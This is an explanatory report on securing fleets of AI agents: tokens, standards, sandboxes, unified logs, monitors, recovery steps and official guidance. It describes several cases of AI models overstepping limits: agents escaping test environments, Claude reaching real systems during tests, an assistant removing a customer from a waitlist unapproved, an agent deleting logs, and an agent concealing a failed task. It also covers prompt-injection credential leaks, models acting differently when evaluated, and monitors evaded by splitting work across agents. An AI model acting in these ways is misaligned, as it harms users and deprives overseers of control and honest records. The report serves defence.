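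Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three frameworks for building agents, running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. With default settings, none of the three met any of the requirements or stopped any of the adversaries. Developers therefore can't assume that protection is built in. The results aren't evidence of a bug, because the frameworks don't claim to be authorisation systems. MCP's rules gave partial protection against token theft and none against the other three adversaries.

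Published rules also don't guarantee that services follow them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication. Some of those servers may provide only public information, so they aren't all necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

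To show that the gaps can be closed, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that issues narrowed tokens and checks every tool call. It blocked all four adversaries in their tests, while a baseline with one broad token blocked none. A compromised subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100 with the broker, and all 8,100 with the baseline. These results mostly follow from the design, because the researchers built the baseline without any of the eight protections and no live model took part. The timing result is more informative. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the broker out. However, the broker accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so its protection depends on how well the company guards those identities.

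### The standards in late 2026

Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the parts exist but that no standard combines them for handovers between agents. The table shows the status of the main parts. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | IETF standard since 2020 |
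| Tokens bound to a holder's key | IETF standards since 2020 (mutual TLS) and 2023 (DPoP) |
| SPIFFE | Mature open-source standard in wide use, outside the IETF |
| OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's rules depend | Internet-Draft |
| Transaction tokens | Internet-Draft with working-group agreement, due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues' framework for agents | Adopted by an IETF working group, which replaced it with its own draft by September 2026 |
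| MCP authorisation | Published, latest revision 28 July 2026, optional |
| A2A, including signed Agent Cards | Version 1.0 published in March 2026, 1.0.1 in May |

A2A has been a project of the Agentic AI Foundation since August, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Payments between organisations use a separate protocol, AP2, which more than 60 organisations supported in April, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The number of supporters doesn't show how much money moves through AP2.

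Several individual drafts try to fill the remaining gaps. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token that contains a verifiable record of every handover. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user consent, binding to the holder and narrowing without new kinds of token. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), an earlier proposal to name the agent on the user's consent screen, expired in February 2026. Individuals can submit such drafts without the IETF's endorsement, so a company that builds on one may have to rebuild later. It is safer to build on token exchange and holder-bound tokens, and add the company's own rules for narrowing.

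### Agents that start other agents

Some fleets create agents during the work, so nobody can set each one's permissions in advance. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studied open-source agent frameworks and found that a new subagent could inherit its parent's memory and broad access to tools, even if its job needed little of either. The subagent could also keep using an outdated copy of the memory after someone had corrected the parent's copy.

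The authorisation server can limit each new agent's permissions by giving it its own identity and a token with fewer permissions than its parent's. When the company revokes the parent's token, it must also revoke every token derived from it. But tokens don't control what is in an agent's memory. If the orchestrator starts a subagent to query one invoice, the company must separately ensure that the subagent receives only that invoice and any later corrections to it.

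### A valid token for a false invoice

Suppose the forged approval described earlier leads the original ledger agent to record a false debt of £4,000. The authorisation server checks that there is an entry below the £5,000 limit and issues a token. The payment service confirms that the signature, key, payee and amount are correct, and sends the money. The log accurately records that the payment agent acted for the orchestrator under the finance manager's authority, although the manager never saw the invoice.

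This is another case of the confused deputy problem, which better tokens don't remove. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks this adversary, but it can do so only when the attacker wants something the token doesn't permit. Their definition of the adversary also covers misuse of authority that an agent properly holds, which the broker can't block.

A service can't easily check a request against the user's purpose, because people usually state their purpose in ordinary language. As AGNTCY explains, a token can specify an action, a resource and a task number, but no service can check a request against a purpose such as "pay what we owe". A person who has time to look at both the original purpose and the exact request can judge whether the request fits.

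A token restricts an agent only at services that check the token. AGNTCY cites the July incident with OpenAI's agents as a reason to limit authority to a single task. But those agents escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw, which a narrower token would not have fixed.

Narrow tokens limit an attacker's options. Someone who hijacks the orchestrator can't change the payee, raise the amount or pay an invoice that has no ledger entry. The attacker would first have to get a false debt into the ledger, so the company should protect the ledger's checks on orders and deliveries as carefully as it protects the bank credential.

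## Running a fleet: inventory, monitoring and recovery

Permissions that suit a fleet on its first day can stop suiting it as the company adds agents, changes models and abandons projects. Somebody has to keep track of the agents, notice when one misbehaves, stop it and repair what it changed. In this section, "narrow" describes an agent's permissions and its *environment*, which is the files, programs and network connections it can reach on the machine where it runs.

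The fullest official advice on this work is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together.

### Knowing which agents exist

An inventory, or register, lists every agent a company runs. The table shows possible entries for the mail reader in the redesigned invoice fleet and for an abandoned experiment.

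| Entry | Mail reader | Supplier chatbot pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Accounts manager | An employee who left in June |
| Purpose | Extract five fields from each invoice | Answer suppliers' questions about payment |
| Access | Read one invoice at a time | Read the whole invoice mailbox, send email |
| Stored data | None | Saved conversations, a shared folder |
| Next review | 31 March | None |

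The pilot is an example of *agent sprawl*, the build-up of agents that nobody manages. It has no owner to notice that it can still read strangers' emails and send replies.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't listed. The comparison can reveal agents that an employee started without telling anyone, as well as registered agents that aren't running but whose credentials may still work.

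Denying access to unregistered agents matters more than keeping the list, because people forget to update lists. If the company's authorisation server issues tokens only to registered agents, an employee's new agent won't work until somebody registers it. This doesn't catch an agent that uses the employee's own login, so the company also has to look for signs that software is using a person's login, such as 400 records opened in a minute.

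People can't register agents by hand if an orchestrator starts 40 of them for two minutes each. The register can instead have one entry for each type of subagent, listing its permitted parent, maximum number and maximum lifetime, and the software can add individual agents automatically.

Survey evidence on unmanaged agents is thin. In the Cequence-sponsored survey of 202 leaders mentioned earlier, 65% said they had seen agents act outside their intended scope. That figure doesn't show how often it happened or how much harm it did, and Cequence benefits from concern about the problem. Leaders also can't report agents they don't know about, so the survey probably undercounts unmanaged agents. Network and login records would give a better count.

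### Testing before release

The agencies recommend testing agents with different tools and levels of autonomy, both alone and alongside other agents. They also suggest chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. The invoice company could connect a copy of its fleet to a fake bank, send the copy genuine and false invoices, and shut down the supplier-lookup agent halfway through a batch.

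A clean test result still leaves some uncertainty. If the fleet pays none of *n* false invoices, the highest failure rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, and even then it applies only to the kinds of false invoice the testers thought of. The agencies also warn that models may behave differently when somebody is evaluating them.

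For these reasons they recommend releasing agents gradually. The invoice fleet could prepare payments for a month while clerks continued to make the real ones, and the company could compare the two. It could then let the fleet pay bills under £100, and raise the limit if the results were good. The company should test the fleet again whenever it changes a model or adds a tool, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

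Test environments need securing too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Before each test, an engineer should therefore try to reach outside systems from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

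### Isolating each agent

Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes a single agent that reads customers' requests in a log, checks performance figures and searches old incident reports. The agent has credentials for three systems, and personal data from the requests stays in the same memory as everything else. Red Hat proposes running the agent's tools in a *sandbox*, which is a restricted environment for running a program. The sandbox denies everything by default, and the core of the operating system controls which files the tools can open, which system operations they can request and which programs can use the network.

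Human approval is a poor substitute for such limits. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Adding a sandbox cut the requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. A fleet makes the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a job involving five agents can produce five approval requests, none of which shows the whole job. They also warn against approving requests automatically when nobody answers, since an attacker can send one on a Friday evening, when it is likely to go unanswered.

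A sandbox can also protect a company when an attacker has fooled the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them would have prevented the leak. Training the model to distrust documents wouldn't have helped, because the instructions came from its user.

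The list of permitted connections needs care, however. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now checks both. An invoice company that lets an agent use a file-sharing site has the same problem, because anyone can open an account there.

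Isolation can also make agents harder to monitor, which companies may discover late. Cowork originally ran in a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a separate computer, and customers' security programs couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export the event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A company that plans to give each agent its own sandbox should therefore decide how to monitor the agents before it builds the sandboxes.

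### Following one payment through the logs

If each agent keeps its own log, anyone investigating a suspicious payment has to work out what happened from several files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log of everything that passes between agents. Such a log might contain the entries below for the forged approval described earlier, in the original fleet of five agents. All the entries have the same task number.

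| Time | Software that made the entry | Event | What it was based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Mail system | Mail reader opens message 8841 | Supplier's email |
| 09:14:09 | Message service | Mail reader reports "approved by purchasing manager" | Message 8841 |
| 09:14:15 | Message service | Orchestrator tells the ledger agent to record an exception | Mail reader's report |
| 09:14:21 | Accounting system | Ledger agent adds entry 5530 for £4,000 | Orchestrator's request |
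| 09:14:40 | Payment service | Payment agent pays £4,000 | Entry 5530 |

Each event looks legitimate on its own. An investigator can follow the last column upwards to trace the payment back to the supplier's email and see that no manager was involved. This works only if the company's software, rather than the agents, records the source at each handover, because an agent may describe its sources wrongly.

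Agents also shouldn't be able to change the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent installs software updates, and a malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up" the firewall's logs. The agent does both because it has broad access. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

Logs are less useful for preventing harm, because a check has to happen before an action to stop it. Such checks make mistakes. According to Anthropic, the one in Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Suppose a fleet runs 100,000 commands a day and 100 of them overstep. The check would stop about 83 and miss about 17, but it would also block about 400 harmless commands, so only about one in six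 blocked commands would be a real problem. Staff who review the blocked commands could easily get used to dismissing them.

Monitoring each agent separately can miss harm that is spread across several. Anderson cites GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used Claude. The attackers deliberately divided harmful work among agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise it. A monitor for the invoice fleet should therefore group events by task number and track totals such as the amount paid to each supplier per week.

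Companies also need an inventory of their logs. Anthropic reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which nobody had known to include. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

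### Stopping a fleet and repairing the damage

An administrator can stop an agent in a second, like a single program, but this only ends the agent's loop. Whatever it has already saved, sent or asked others to do remains.

| What remains | Why stopping the agent isn't enough | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks | Other agents or outside services are already working on them | Cancel the task at every agent that received it |
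| Credentials | Someone with a stolen token doesn't need the agent | Revoke the token and those derived from it |
| Memories | The agent loads them again when it restarts | Remove the false entry and everything based on it |
| Files | Other agents and people may have copies | Restore an earlier version and trace the copies |
| Business records | The accounting system treats them as genuine | Reverse the false entries |
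| Payments and emails | They have left the company | Ask the bank or the recipient for help, which may fail |

The agent itself may also need repair, because blocking a malicious email doesn't necessarily fix the agent that read it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that an outside attack may start an agent's bad behaviour, but the agent is "rogue" because of how it behaves afterwards.

For the invoice company, a sensible order would be:

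1. Block payments at the payment service. Telling the orchestrator to stop isn't reliable, because an attacker may control the orchestrator.
2. Revoke the fleet's tokens, empty the task queue and turn off anything that restarts agents automatically.
3. Copy the memories, files and logs before anyone changes them.
4. Use the log to find the source of the false information and everything that depended on it.
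5. Correct those records and try to recover the money.
6. Restart the fleet with payments still blocked, test it with the same attack, and then restore its permissions one at a time.

In the fifth step, it is safer to keep the current ledger and reverse the affected entries individually than to restore everything from a backup. Suppose a false entry got into the fleet's memory on Monday and the company finds it on Thursday. At 10,000 invoices a month, the fleet has handled about 1,400 invoices in between, nearly all of them genuine. Restoring Monday's copy of the ledger would erase the record of those payments without reversing the bank transfers, so the fleet could pay the same bills again. The company can reverse individual entries only if it recorded where each one came from.

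The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of agents so that operators can go back to one that behaved well. Going back works for instructions, models and settings, which the company controls completely, but it doesn't undo what the agents did elsewhere.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on press reports that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't put them back. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already recommended ways to halt agents and reverse their actions. The simplest way to make a change reversible is to have ordinary software first save the old value and the name of someone authorised to restore it.

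### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic used many of these controls in an experiment it published in November 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995. To formalise it, the agents had to write every step in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning.

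All the agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One was the lead and 999 were helpers, but the helpers had no specialities and every agent had the same tools. Their environment was narrow, and their roles hardly were. The work passed through several controls:

1. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, on its own small virtual machine, without internet access.
2. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, checked each command and file edit before it ran.
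3. A gateway outside the sandboxes carried requests to the Claude model, a shared store of Lean files and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks and leave notes.
4. A grader checked the proofs that agents submitted.
5. A separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's earlier formalisation took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and used about 6 billion output tokens. The new run used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. The new team also started with 47 results proved in the earlier project, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of progress.

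Separate machines helped with reliability as well as security. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The monitor had to be automatic, because a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100,000 hours to read 2 billion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

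The agents' task was much easier to secure than an invoice fleet's. All their material came from Anthropic, so no stranger could send them an injection. They also didn't need the internet, whereas an invoice fleet needs access to its mailbox and bank. Lean rejects a faulty proof whichever agent wrote it, but no program can tell from an invoice alone whether the boxes arrived. If the run had gone wrong, Anthropic could have deleted the sandboxes, files and database and started again, without having to repay any supplier.

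A note in the database could reach all 1,000 agents, so they weren't isolated from each other. A false note might have wasted a lot of work, though it couldn't have made Lean accept a false theorem. In a business fleet, a false note could affect payments. The grader checks only the proof, not how an agent behaved while writing it, so the classifier and the monitor are worth keeping even on a task this well defined.

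### Official and professional guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance is advice and creates no new legal duties. The agencies also recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on the handovers. They want the people who design or run a system, not the agents, to decide when it needs human approval.

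The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an invoice fleet that makes payments, though it might allow one that prepares them for a clerk. They suggest that companies consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to agents.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve, and adding a person when the stakes are high. However, the agents' agreement means little unless they check different evidence.

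OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, is a professional community known for its lists of common software risks. It announced its list for agents in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The examples in the middle column below apply the list to the invoice fleet.

| Risk | Example in the invoice fleet | Incident the announcement names |
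|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an invoice redirects the mail reader | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | An agent deletes records it should only add to | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker uses a leaked credential | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside currency converter turns malicious | GitHub's MCP service |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment gets an agent to run a program | AutoGPT |
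| Memory and context poisoning | A false approval stays in shared memory | Gemini |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges a request from the orchestrator | None |
| Cascading failures | One wrong supplier number leads to many wrong entries | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive summary gets a clerk to approve a false bill | None |
| Rogue agents | An agent conceals a failed task | Replit |

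Sotiropoulos and colleagues say none of these risks is theoretical, but they name no incident for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two risks that depend most on having a fleet. According to Aikido, a security vendor, the list also introduces *least agency*, the principle that an agent should have only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This goes beyond least privilege. For example, replacing the invoice orchestrator with a fixed program reduces its agency even if its access stays the same.

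The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to work on security, identity and how agents connect with each other, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Vaughan's *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that by late June NIST was drafting "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and that its paper on agent identity had received more than 200 public comments. The law firm Pillsbury expects this work may eventually influence what buyers and regulators require.

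For binding rules, Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) points to the EU's AI Act and US government procurement requirements, and it advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart generally give a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, whether an employee or an agent caused it. A company that can't trace data through its fleet will struggle to report accurately in that time.

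Of the 16 frameworks that Nguyen and colleagues compared, OWASP's agent security work scored highest overall, at 65.3% coverage, and also came first for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office came first for development and operation. Five of the 193 threats had no coverage in any framework. Non-determinism, the tendency of agents to act differently when given the same input, was the least covered category, with an average score of 1.231 on a three-point scale.

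Nguyen and colleagues score OWASP at 65.3% but also say that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both can be true if the scale runs from one to three and the percentage is the average score divided by three. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just under the 2 that the researchers treat as the minimum, and a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%. The ratings also measure whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. A company could reasonably use OWASP's list to design its fleet and the Defense Department's toolkit to run it, but it would still have to test its own controls.
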